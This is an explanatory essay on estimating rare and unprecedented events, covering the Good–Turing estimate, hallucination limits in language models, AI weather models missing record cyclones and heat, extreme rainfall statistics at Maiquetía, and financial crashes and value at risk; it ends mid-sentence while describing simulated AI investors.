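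Here (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1) is the probability that kind i is absent from the first n − 1 cases, and pᵢ is the probability that the next case is of that kind. The sum is therefore the probability that, after n − 1 cases, the next one will be of a kind not seen before. One case more or less hardly matters in a large record, so

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/n

Suppose the test drivers of an automated car have taken over the controls 1,000 times, and engineers have sorted these interventions by cause. If 120 causes occurred exactly once, the chance that the next intervention will have a new cause is about 120/1,000, or 12%.

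The chance that the next intervention will have a new cause can be estimated by dividing the number of causes seen only once by the total number of interventions, not by the number of different causes. For example, nearly half of the different words Shakespeare used appear only once, but his works run to nearly 900,000 words in total, so the chance that his next word would have been new is less than 2%.

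The estimate assumes that the cases are independent and that the process stays the same. If one confusing set of roadworks caused fifty interventions in a week, the record contains less information than its size suggests. New software or a move to another city can introduce causes at a rate that the old record does not reflect. As with the bus app's blind spot, merging causes into broader categories can only lower the estimate. The estimate also covers only how often new causes appear, not how much harm they do, so the causes behind that 12% might all be harmless, or one of them might be deadly.

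### Facts that appear once

A similar calculation applies to false statements by language models. Nothing about a person's name or career reveals their birthday, so a model can state it reliably only if the training text contained it. The text may mention Einstein's birthday many times, another person's once in an obituary, and most people's never. By the Good–Turing argument, the share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person approximates how often the next question will be about someone whose birthday never appears in the text. Any date the model gives for such a person will almost certainly be wrong.

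Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a lower limit on the error rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far the probabilities it gives to answers differ from the frequencies in the training text.

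Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full formula gives a lower limit, which for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. The errors are mainly about people the training data never mentioned, and the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many such people there are.

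For the result to hold, each answer must be random and unrelated to the others, questions must arrive in the same proportions as in training, and the training text must contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect a higher error rate with more realistic text, which does contain errors. The most important assumption is that the model is well calibrated. They argue that the first stage of training tends to produce good calibration because it rewards the model for matching the frequencies in the text.

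The limit therefore applies to base models, which have been through only that first stage. Kalai and colleagues deny that such errors are inevitable in general. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, though it would be badly calibrated. They argue that errors persist in finished chatbots largely because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

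*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the result, found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, or about systematic facts such as sums. Real book and article titles tend to appear repeatedly, so invented ones need another explanation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper's lower limit on errors becomes meaningless once the training set is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it. It also separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the stronger claim that the error rate roughly equals the probability of meeting an unseen fact.

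### How far larger and pretrained models close the gap

Most rare events are less arbitrary than birthdays. An unusual traffic scene still contains roads and cars, and a rare disease may share signs with common diseases. A model already trained on a large general dataset might therefore need fewer examples of the rare event.

In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) compared models trained only on an unbalanced set of images with models that started from such pretraining. The table gives the best accuracy they report for each. The skin lesion and X-ray figures are averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

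| Images | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 60.9% | 77.2% |
| Places | 41.2% | 51.5% |
| Plant and animal species | 76.1% | 80.2% |
| Skin lesions | 65.9% | 72.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 24.6% | 20.8% |

On everyday objects and places, pretraining helped the rare classes most. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) reports 53.8% accuracy on the rare classes of the same places dataset, slightly above the best overall score in the table. The likely reason is that a kind of place with only a handful of photos in the dataset may appear in thousands of photos on the web.

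Chest X-rays look very different from most web photos, and pretraining did not help on them. With the ordinary loss, the pretrained model's accuracy on the rare findings was 0%. Correcting the loss for class frequency raised this to 11.3% but lowered accuracy on the common findings from 31.9% to 15.6%. The two medical comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained model also had a different and larger design. The larger design makes its failure to beat the smaller model on X-rays more striking.

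Results for driving are also mixed. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested models on a thousand unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert, with 4 for a safe path that ignored the instruction. Two standard models averaged 3.29 and 3.52. The best model, Alpamayo 2, which writes out its reasoning before acting, averaged 5.06. But its median score was 3.5, the same as for both standard models, so it did no better on a typical scene.

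The written reasoning does not seem to explain the higher average. When Wagner and colleagues removed it from four models, the scores changed by no more than 0.16 points, and three of the four improved slightly.

Training on reasoning may still help. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on an earlier model of the same name, measured the average distance between the path a human driver took and the closest of six predicted paths. Adding written explanations to the training data reduced this error from 83 to 79 centimetres in ordinary scenes and from 99 to 87 in difficult ones, cutting the gap between them by about half. The two findings are compatible if the explanations improve what the network learns, even when the text it later writes does not affect the path it predicts.

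Increasing model size alone helped much less. In ordinary scenes, with no route information and no explanations in training, a model with six times as many parameters had almost the same error, about 97 centimetres. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes another driving system, STR2, whose developers increased both its size and its training data. STR2 got the best results on a standard test, but on a test of unusual situations it was only slightly better than a planner that follows fixed rules. *SAH-Drive* attributes this to too few unusual situations in the training data.

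## Disasters larger than any on record

Giving rare examples more weight helps only if the data contains some. It contains no examples of a storm more severe than any on record, so a forecast of one has to be based on milder events. Statisticians fit a curve to the largest recorded values and extend it. Developers of AI weather models hope that a network trained on past storms has learned enough about how storms work to predict a stronger one. Both methods depend on severe events continuing the pattern of milder ones, and both have produced badly wrong predictions.

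### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory, which researchers have recently begun to apply to language models too, discards most of the data. An analyst who wants to know about very heavy rain picks a high threshold, such as 27 mm in a day, and studies only the days that exceeded it. For a wide range of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold closely follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

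P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale τ (tau) is in millimetres. The shape parameter ξ (xi) determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/τ), and each additional τ of rain makes such a day about 2.7 times rarer. If ξ is negative, no event can have an excess above τ/|ξ|.

Extrapolation is possible because the shape stays the same at higher thresholds. If excesses over 27 mm follow a generalised Pareto distribution, excesses over 100 mm or 300 mm follow one with the same ξ and a different scale. An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from moderately heavy rain and apply it to amounts nobody has recorded. If N days a year exceed the threshold u, then

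return period of a day above x = (1/N) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/τ)^(1/ξ)

The result is extremely sensitive to the shape ξ. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) used a threshold of 27 mm for the airport at Maiquetía, on the coast of Venezuela, where daily rainfall exceeded it 3.74 times a year on average. For each shape in the table, we choose τ so that a day above 100 mm comes once in ten years, then calculate the return period of a day above 410.4 mm.

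| Shape ξ | Scale τ | Return period, 100 mm | Return period, 410.4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 24.0 mm | 10 years | infinite (the limit is 267 mm) |
| 0 | 20.2 mm | 10 years | 49 million years |
| 0.1 | 16.7 mm | 10 years | 40,000 years |
| 0.2 | 13.7 mm | 10 years | 3,300 years |
| 0.3 | 11.2 mm | 10 years | 870 years |

Several decades of rainfall records may not be enough to choose between these rows. Over 38 years, we would expect about 28 days above 60 mm if ξ is 0 and about 23 if ξ is 0.1. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, yet the two return periods differ by a factor of about 1,200.

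The method also assumes that the heavy-rain days are independent, that the climate does not change, and that the threshold is high enough for the formula to apply. Belzile and Davison note that the formula is exact only in the limit, so extrapolating far beyond the data always introduces some bias. In their simulations with 20 to 50 values above the threshold, the estimates of ξ tended to be too low. Extending such a fit too far tends to underestimate the size of extreme events, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

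### A storm expected once in 17.6 million years

On 15 December 1999, 410.4 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía, almost three times the previous daily record, according to *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003). The storm caused landslides and torrents of debris that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

Earlier studies had used the Gumbel distribution, a traditional model for each year's largest value that assumes ξ is zero. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compared the Gumbel distribution with less restrictive methods, using rainfall data from before the disaster.

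| Method | Return period of 410.4 mm in a day |
|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, ξ assumed to be 0 | 17,600,000 years |
| Yearly maxima, ξ estimated from the data | 4,280 years |
| Yearly maxima, averaged over plausible parameter values | 660 years |
| All days of heavy rain, averaged in the same way | 260 years |
| All days of heavy rain, with two seasons | 130 years |

The return period is about 4,100 times shorter when ξ is estimated rather than assumed. Averaging the annual probability over plausible values of ξ shortens it further, because the heavier tails contribute nearly all of the probability. If the four values from 0 to 0.3 in the earlier table were equally plausible, the average annual probability would be about one in 2,700, even though two of them give return periods of 40,000 years or more. The last two improvements come from using every day of heavy rain, not just the worst in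 each year, and from letting the wet and dry seasons have different tails.

If the return period is 130 years, the chance of such a day within 50 years is about one in three. If the return period is 17.6 million years, the chance is about one in 350,000. An engineer would have reason to plan for the first risk but would almost certainly ignore the second.

Coles and Pericchi knew about the disaster when they chose their model, so hindsight may have influenced their choices. Sisson and colleagues tested one of those choices by letting the data determine the number of seasons. From the rainfall before the disaster, they estimated an 87% probability that there were two seasons and practically no probability that there was only one. The return period stayed at 130 years. Assuming that ξ is exactly zero also needed more justification than estimating it.

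Another warning came in February 1951, when a storm mentioned by Belzile and Davison reportedly brought 282 mm of rain to Maiquetía over consecutive days and 529 mm to a neighbouring station in the mountains. The airport's daily measurements don't include this storm because they began only in 1961.

Adding the 1999 storm to the data shortens the estimated return period to 70 years, which is probably too low. Belzile and Davison explain that treating a disaster as an ordinary data point exaggerates the risk if that disaster prompted the analysis.

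Less restrictive methods aren't always better, either. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, averaging over plausible parameters gave a 1,000-year daily rainfall of more than 1,400 mm, compared with 312 mm from the simplest Gumbel fit. Sisson and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure may be physically unrealistic, and that engineers can't always afford to build for such a cautious estimate. Statistics alone aren't enough to choose between the two figures, because the record contains nothing close to a 1,000-year storm or a physical limit.

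### Forecasts that stopped at the training limit

Engineers can use return periods to help design dams, but predicting whether this week's storm will be the exceptional one requires a model of how that storm will develop. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Most AI weather models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the weather a few hours ahead, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next.

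Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast a cyclone stronger than any it has learned from. They retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on different versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), where lower pressure means a stronger storm. Besides the full data, they used four reduced training sets:

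- **No strong cyclones:** they removed times when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which roughly meant cyclones of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. This took out a quarter of the data.
- **Random removal:** they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong cyclones.
- **No strong cyclones in the western Pacific:** they kept those in other oceans.
- **No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic:** again, they kept the others.

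They trained five models on each version of the training set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. In ERA5, the pressure in all of these storms fell below 970 hPa. They ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

The models trained on the full data forecast the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Models trained on a random subset of the data did about as well, so a smaller training set was not enough to cause failure.

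The models trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. As the real storms approached 988 hPa, the forecast storms nearly stopped strengthening, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts started from a storm already stronger than the training limit, the models predicted that it would weaken.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full or randomly reduced datasets showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa. All 255 forecasts from models trained without strong cyclones showed its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days, and so showed a moderate Category 3 storm.

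Forecasters often use disagreement between runs to measure uncertainty, but that didn't reveal the problem here because every run missed the danger. Standard accuracy scores didn't reveal it either, because these models were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. A city that relied on their forecasts would have known roughly where the hurricane was going but prepared for a weaker one.

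### Learning from storms in another ocean

The training data for these models still included many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa. Those storms get their energy mainly from temperature differences across the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. Sun and colleagues think these differences are why the examples from outside the tropics did not help.

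Training on strong cyclones from another tropical ocean did help. The models trained without strong western Pacific or North Atlantic cyclones predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the missing region, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as models trained on all the data. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the data implicitly include location, so a network could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

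They performed worse on the other storms, possibly because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. About 51% of the cyclones removed in the worldwide experiment were from the western Pacific.

Similar transfer may explain why GraphCast forecast the 2024 Dubai rainfall so well. But for a cyclone stronger than any since 1979, the training data would contain no storm of that strength from any ocean.

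Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet's forecasts reproduced one physical relationship, the balance in a cyclone between the inward push of air pressure and the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts failed to reproduce it whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The models trained on the full data still forecast the strong storms much better. The lack of strong cyclones in the training data therefore explains FourCastNet's failure better than the error in this balance does, and forcing a network to satisfy the balance might not fix it.

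The experiment covers one type of model and one kind of extreme weather. Training each of the 25 models took about a week on four high-end processors, which is why Sun and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with systems that need more computing power. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they describe this as speculation. There is some evidence against a general limit. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report that their storm generator reproduced Hurricane Harvey's extreme rainfall after they had removed the hurricane from its training data.

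### Better on average, worse on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real record-breaking weather. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the main high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

They divided the world into a grid and found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind at each point in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Anything more extreme in the test year counted as a record. For 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break the record at many neighbouring points and at several times.

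Across all weather on land in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every range. The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead, when a warning is most likely to prompt action. Results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. HRES's error was roughly constant for cold records, and it had only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records.

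The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models share training data. If so, a forecaster who checks one AI model against another is less likely to catch an error than if the models erred independently. A physics-based model is a more useful check because it does not depend on past extremes in the same way.

### The forecaster's dilemma

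Judging forecasts only on record-breaking days can favour a bad forecaster. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 38, 40 or 42 °C, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the record is 41 °C. The best single forecast is 40 °C, which is wrong by 1 degree on average. But on days that break the record, that forecast is 2 degrees too low. An alarmist who always predicts 42 °C is wrong by 2 degrees on average, but exactly right on those days. Statisticians use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for this problem, in which forecasters can do well on a test limited to disasters by always predicting one.

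This kind of selection can also make errors grow with the size of the record. Suppose again that 40 °C is the best possible forecast, and that actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree. On average, days above 41 °C will be 1.5 degrees hotter than forecast, days above 42 °C will be 2.4 degrees hotter, and days above 43 °C will be 3.3 degrees hotter. The average error rises almost linearly with the threshold.

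*Beyond the record* argues against the conclusion that AI models have a built-in limit. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast. Training them to minimise squared error teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out peaks. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts keep more of the extremes.

Zhang and colleagues took several steps to deal with the dilemma. They reported errors for all weather as well as for records. They also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. A model that predicted records too often would have high recall but poor precision. HRES had better precision at the same level of recall. Finally, they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether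 or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate in these cases.

These checks address much of the problem, but the comparison also depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Zhang and colleagues mostly judged the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against the European Centre's own analysis, as is common in the field. *Beyond the record* repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and judged every model against the same data. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES two days ahead when ERA5 was the reference, but larger errors when the European Centre's analysis was the reference.

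The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. On that grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and the other analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both. The finding about wind is more robust. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with every combination of the two datasets, though the AI models did better in some comparisons that selected cases by forecast.

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the narrower question of extrapolation. They compared versions of the same model on the same storms, so selecting extreme storms affected every version. Only the training data differed, and the version trained on data that included strong cyclones could forecast them. The test by Zhang and colleagues separates a failure to extrapolate from smoothing less clearly. Many local records are also unremarkable by world standards, so a global model may have learned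 from similar weather elsewhere.

### What newer models can do

The negative results come mostly from an earlier generation of AI models. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, makes this point about the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested (quoted in Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Newer probabilistic models produce many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so they can give a record some probability even when the average forecast stays below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with extrapolation, since they learn from the same history.

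*Beyond the record* tested four AI weather models against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using land temperatures and winds from 2022. It scored the part of each forecast that lay beyond the old record and included days when no record fell, so that false alarms counted. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18% to 34% better than the ensemble's. The advantage rose to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was set two standard deviations beyond the record. The standard deviation here measures how much the monthly extreme at each place varied from year to year. Ten days ahead, the advantage at the record itself was only 2% to 10%.

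Much of the improvement for extreme heat came from fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat beyond the two-standard-deviation threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases in the test were that hot, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, Google's AI model WeatherNext 2 had an error 18% larger than the ensemble's. For extreme cold, its error beyond the threshold was about half the ensemble's when such cold occurred. Results for wind varied between models.

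Reducing false alarms is valuable because a city that often receives false warnings may stop acting on them. But fewer false alarms are weak evidence that a model can predict the severity of a heatwave worse than any on record. The results also depend on the choice of reference. Measured against the European Centre's analysis, three of the four AI models generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record itself, though most did better farther beyond it.

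Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, 53 of them from the 2025 season. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. An operational version of GenCast, another Google model, did so for 78%.

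Both AI models still underestimated the strongest winds in the first several days of their forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Google had first trained both models on ERA5 and then refined them on the European Centre's analysis, which has stronger cyclone winds, but their forecast intensities remained close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues think this may be a lasting effect of the first stage of training. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model can match its training data closely and still underestimate a hurricane's winds.

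Accurate tracks are less surprising than accurate intensities would be. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone mostly follows large-scale winds, which are common in the data even when the cyclone is exceptional. A forecast can therefore be reliable about where a storm will go but unreliable about how strong it will become.

Some of the error in intensity seems easy to correct. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction to one of the European Centre's AI models. The corrected forecasts of maximum wind and minimum pressure were competitive with the best operational methods from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. The original model's output must have contained information about intensity that its raw wind speeds did not reflect. However, the correction would have to extrapolate for a cyclone stronger than any used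 to develop it.

| Test | AI models | Weather tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | FourCastNet (retrained) | 20 Category 5 cyclones, 2018–2023 | Failed without strong cyclones in training, but learned partly from other oceans |
| Zhang and colleagues | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | Records in 2018 and 2020 | Less accurate than the physics-based model |
| *Beyond the record* | Four probabilistic models, including WeatherNext 2 | Records in 2022 | Better overall for heat and cold against ERA5, mixed for wind |
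| Chalumeau and colleagues | GenCast, FourCastNet 3, FGN | 178 cyclones, 2021–2023 and 2025 | Better tracks, but winds often too weak |

The tests of newer models show that the earlier results do not apply to every AI forecast of a record-breaking event. None of these tests removed strong storms from the training data, so they do not show whether a probabilistic model could forecast a Category 5 cyclone after learning only from weak ones.

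Hybrid models, which combine learned components with physical equations, might extrapolate better because the equations do not change when an event exceeds the old record. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested one. *WP-MIP* (2026), the plan for a large comparison of AI, hybrid and physics-based models, includes a study of extremes, but it covers a single year, which its organisers acknowledge will contain few of them. Removing known extremes from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did, allows testing without waiting for a new disaster, but retraining the model costs money.

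## Financial crises that differ from every earlier one

Unlike a hurricane, a market can change course because people have read the forecast. Investors react to forecasts, to rules and to one another, and when many of them change their behaviour at once, they can cause a crash that is larger than any on record and comes about in a new way.

### Value at risk and the crash of 1987

Banks often summarise market risk with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. Suppose a portfolio is worth $100 million, and its daily returns follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The 99% value at risk for one day is therefore

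2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million

The portfolio should lose more than this on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. The figure doesn't measure how much more.

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20%, or 20 standard deviations in the bell-curve model. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Probability Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues analysed 40 million data points from trading on three major US stock markets in 1994 and 1995. They found that the distribution of price changes has a power-law tail with an exponent of about 3, which makes a fall four times as large about 64 (4³) times rarer.

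To compare the two models, we give them the same value at risk and assume that the power law holds for all larger losses.

| Fall in one day | Bell curve | Power law, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33% or more | once in 100 days | once in 100 days |
| 5% or more | once in 14,000 years | once in 4 years |
| 20% or more | once in 10⁸⁶ years | once in 250 years |

A bank using either model would report a value at risk of $2.33 million, but the 1987 crash is a realistic possibility only under the power law. The 250-year figure is rough because the exponent comes from two years without a crash. The choice of method also matters in practice, since according to Informa Connect, six or seven standard methods give very different estimates of risk from the same 4,000 days of prices.

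Neither model explains why prices fell. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, names portfolio insurance as one contributor. Investors who used this strategy sold as prices fell to limit their losses. Their selling pushed prices lower, which led them to sell more. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, found that the 1987 crash was about as large as their model of trading predicted from the quantities sold. In 1929, prices fell by less than the model predicted, possibly because investors sold more slowly. The size of a crash therefore depends partly on how much investors sell, and how fast, once prices start to fall. Past prices contain little information about that if the selling strategy is new.

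### Why a better tail was not enough in August 2007

A power law would have made the 1987 crash believable but would not have prepared anyone for August 2007. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) examines hedge funds that used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others. The two sides were meant to balance, so that market-wide rises or falls would have little effect. On 7 and 8 August these funds lost heavily while other markets barely moved. Some of the most consistently profitable funds were soon down 5% to 30% for the month. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

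In the power-law model above, a loss of 25 standard deviations occurs about once in 500 years. If days were independent, such losses on three consecutive days would occur about once in 8 trillion years. Making the tail heavier does not solve this problem, because the days were not independent and one day's losses led to the next day's selling.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on loans. The sales hurt other funds with similar holdings, which then sold to reduce their risk and caused further losses. Khandani and Lo call this explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. But it fits the rebound on 10 August, which suggests that prices had fallen because of forced selling and not because the companies were worth less.

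They also simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and betting against the best. CFO magazine reports that a fund using it would have lost more than 27% of its assets from 7 to 9 August and gained about 24% on 10 August. A fund that started with $100 million would have fallen to about $73 million and recovered to about $90 million. If it had halved its positions just before the rebound, it would have ended with about $82 million. Cutting risk was a reasonable way to avoid ruin, but it locked in part of the loss that the rebound would have reversed.

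Diversification failed too. If N strategies each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The average of ten uncorrelated strategies has a standard deviation about 32% as large as a single strategy's. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 91%, nearly three times as much. Kane and Enos (2008), in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, report that correlations between usually uncorrelated portfolios rose above 80% that month. A risk manager who had estimated every strategy's tail perfectly but used the usual correlations would still have greatly underestimated the combined loss.

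An earlier crisis would have been misleading training data. In August 1998, when Russia's default shook hedge funds around the world, Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. A system trained on that episode could have learned that funds using this kind of strategy were safe in a crisis.

### The argument that crises defeat learning

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to do well at the routine supervision of individual firms, where data are plentiful, rules are mostly fixed and mistakes are cheap. They are much more doubtful about crises that threaten the whole financial system. Combined with a point from Danielsson's slides about survival, their argument runs as follows:

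1. Systemic crises are infrequent. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has one in only one year out of 43.
2. Each crisis is unique in its details, and regulators need those details to prevent it.
3. Financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day they care most about survival.
4. Nobody knows beforehand how firms will react under severe stress, and changes in the rules change their reactions.
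5. Therefore, a system that learns from past data knows least about the behaviour that will matter most in the next crisis.

Researchers can reduce the shortage of crisis data by combining countries and going further back in time. Twenty countries over 150 years provide 3,000 country-years. At a rate of one in 43, about 70 of those are crisis years. The number of independent examples is smaller, because a crisis like that of 2008 strikes many countries at once. Many of the older crises also happened before deposit insurance or modern central banking.

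Whether each crisis is unique depends on how much detail we include, so the claim is harder to judge. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that all crises have the same underlying causes. Firms borrow too much, everyone tries to protect themselves under stress, and the system is so opaque that firms stop trusting one another. The 2008 crisis was distinct in its details, as banks had packaged risky mortgages into complex securities and kept the safest and riskiest slices. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, people recognised only afterwards that this was the main channel of the crisis.

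The common causes are still useful as warning signs. Borrowing, for example, magnifies losses predictably. A fund with positions worth eight times its own capital loses 8% of that capital when the positions lose 1%. Before August 2007, the profits of Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy had been declining for years while the money invested in such strategies grew, so funds needed to borrow more to maintain their returns. An analyst could have seen that these funds were becoming fragile without knowing who would sell first.

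Early-warning models estimate the risk of a crisis from signs such as rapid growth in lending. Even a good model would raise many false alarms. If it flagged 80% of crisis years and 20% of calm ones, then out of 4,300 country-years it would flag 80 of the 100 crisis years and 840 of the 4,200 calm years. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

This is still almost four times the usual risk of 2.3%. By the rule used for tornado warnings, acting on every warning would be worthwhile if a missed crisis did more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. A small increase in the capital that banks must hold could easily meet that condition, but closing a bank might not. A model this good could therefore justify modest precautions even if it couldn't predict how the next crisis would unfold.

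Crises could keep happening even if they were predictable. Daníelsson (2024), in *The Puzzling Persistence of Financial Crises*, considers whether crises are too unique to learn from or whether we fail to learn for other reasons. In his 2026 slides, he gives one such reason: politicians are often unwilling to accept costs today to prevent a crisis years later. More data would not help with that. Daníelsson and Uthemann reason that the details of a crisis must have been new, because supervisors would otherwise have prevented it. This assumes that supervisors act on every danger they recognise. It also leaves out the crises they prevented, which do not appear in the record.

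### Reactions that change with the rules

The claim that reactions are unpredictable has better historical support. Until the 1970s, many economists relied on a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and companies changed how they negotiated wages and set prices, and inflation rose without the expected fall in unemployment. The earlier data were accurate, but they described people living under a different policy. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a pattern in past behaviour may not survive a policy based on it.

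AI could make this problem worse. Saphir reports that the economist Markus Brunnermeier expects AI systems to predict central bankers' decisions before the bankers make them, and to devise strategies to get around them. Supervisory stress tests can reveal some reactions in advance, but firms may also adapt to the tests.

The switch from profit to survival is one such reaction. VoxEU's *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* argues that this switch makes statistics from normal times useless for predicting how likely crises are or what banks will do in them. Danielsson's ratio of 999 days spent pursuing profit to one spent pursuing survival is an illustration, not a measurement. A 99% value at risk based on 1,000 days depends on roughly the ten worst losses, and at that ratio nine of the ten would come from days when firms were still pursuing profit.

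Agents that can reason about a situation, instead of only extending past patterns, can predict some events that have no precedent. A trader who knows that a fund has borrowed heavily can work out that it will have to sell after a large loss, even if the fund has never done so before. It is harder to predict what everyone else will do at the same time.

### Run or stay

Danielsson explains that when a shock hits, a firm can either *run*, by selling assets and withdrawing its money, or *stay*. Staying is right unless a crisis follows. But a crisis is more likely if many firms run, so each firm has to guess what the others will do.

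Hesitating in a financial crisis can lead to large losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Depositors can also face a choice between acting quickly and waiting. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

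Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, tested how AI investors make this choice. Their simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to take their money out early. Those who do so receive 1 each. If W other investors leave, each one who stays receives

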